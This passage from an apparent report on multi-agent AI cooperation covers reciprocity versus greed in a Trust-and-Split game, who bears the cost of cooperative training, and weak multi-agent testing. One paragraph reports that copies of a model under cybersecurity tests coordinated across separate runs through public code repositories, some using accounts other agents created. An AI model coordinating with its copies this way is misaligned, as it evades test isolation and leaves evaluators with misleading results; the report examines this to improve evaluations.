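A developer that trains its agents to be considerate bears the burden of doing so, while much of the benefit goes to other people's users. Piche and colleagues mention that AI companies' web crawlers overloaded small code-hosting sites while competing to download training data. The companies got the data, while the sites and their users suffered the outages. Tewolde and colleagues point out that moral training in general has this weakness because it relies on well-meaning developers or users.

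The scores from Trust-and-Split show why reciprocity is easier to sell than generosity. A greedy agent scores higher than a generous one whether its partner is generous (50.6 against 49.9) or greedy (27.5 against 17.5), so a selfish buyer would never choose the generous agent. A reciprocal agent scores 11.6 more than a greedy one when its partner is reciprocal, and 1.3 less when its partner is greedy. If every partner is either reciprocal or greedy, the reciprocal agent is the better choice once more than about 10% of partners are reciprocal.

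This threshold is only a rough guide because the scores varied between training runs, and the calculation leaves out the cost of training and assumes that reciprocal agents from different developers would cooperate with each other. But it suggests that cooperation could spread without much altruism if enough early adopters met one another. Agents would also have to meet repeatedly, since reciprocity has no effect on a partner that never returns.

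Elsewhere, somebody with an interest in the whole system would have to pay to make agents cooperate. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, distinguishes settings by who governs them. A company that runs every agent has good reason to pay because it gets the full benefit of their cooperation, though it can also use cheaper fixes, such as appointing team leaders or requiring agents to read messages. When several organisations share a platform, its operator can set common rules and perhaps charge for enforcing them, but the open internet has no central authority to do either.

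### Testing agents together

Developers publish little evidence about how their models behave in groups. Companies describe a new model's tests in a *system card*. Anderson found only one multi-agent test in these cards, Vending-Bench Arena, apart from some basic tests of group capabilities in the card for Claude Opus 5. Buyers can't learn much from public rankings either. Tewolde and colleagues identified only two benchmarks that concerned multi-agent systems among the hundreds on three popular leaderboards in April 2026.

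The training experiments suggest ways to improve tests of cooperation. Liu and colleagues recommend testing whether cooperation lasts through repeated interaction, and varying the payoffs and how much of the past a model can see. Developers could also pair their agents with other companies' models and, before releasing an agent, train an opponent to exploit it, as Piche and colleagues did. *Same Method, Different Task* proposes adding lasting reputations to mixed-motive games, which would show whether agents still weigh the group's interest when partners can learn about the agents' past.

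The UK government's AI Security Institute came across coordination between agents during cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Copies of the model were using public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs, and some used accounts that other agents had created. A test that treats each run as independent can miss this coordination or give misleading results because of it.

Reid and colleagues identify multi-agent evaluation and standards for agents' identities as gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill, though they make no policy recommendations. They also warn that some failures between organisations are beyond any one organisation's controls. A company can test its own agents against copies and public models, but it can't test them against a competitor's unreleased agent unless the competitor agrees or a regulator requires it.
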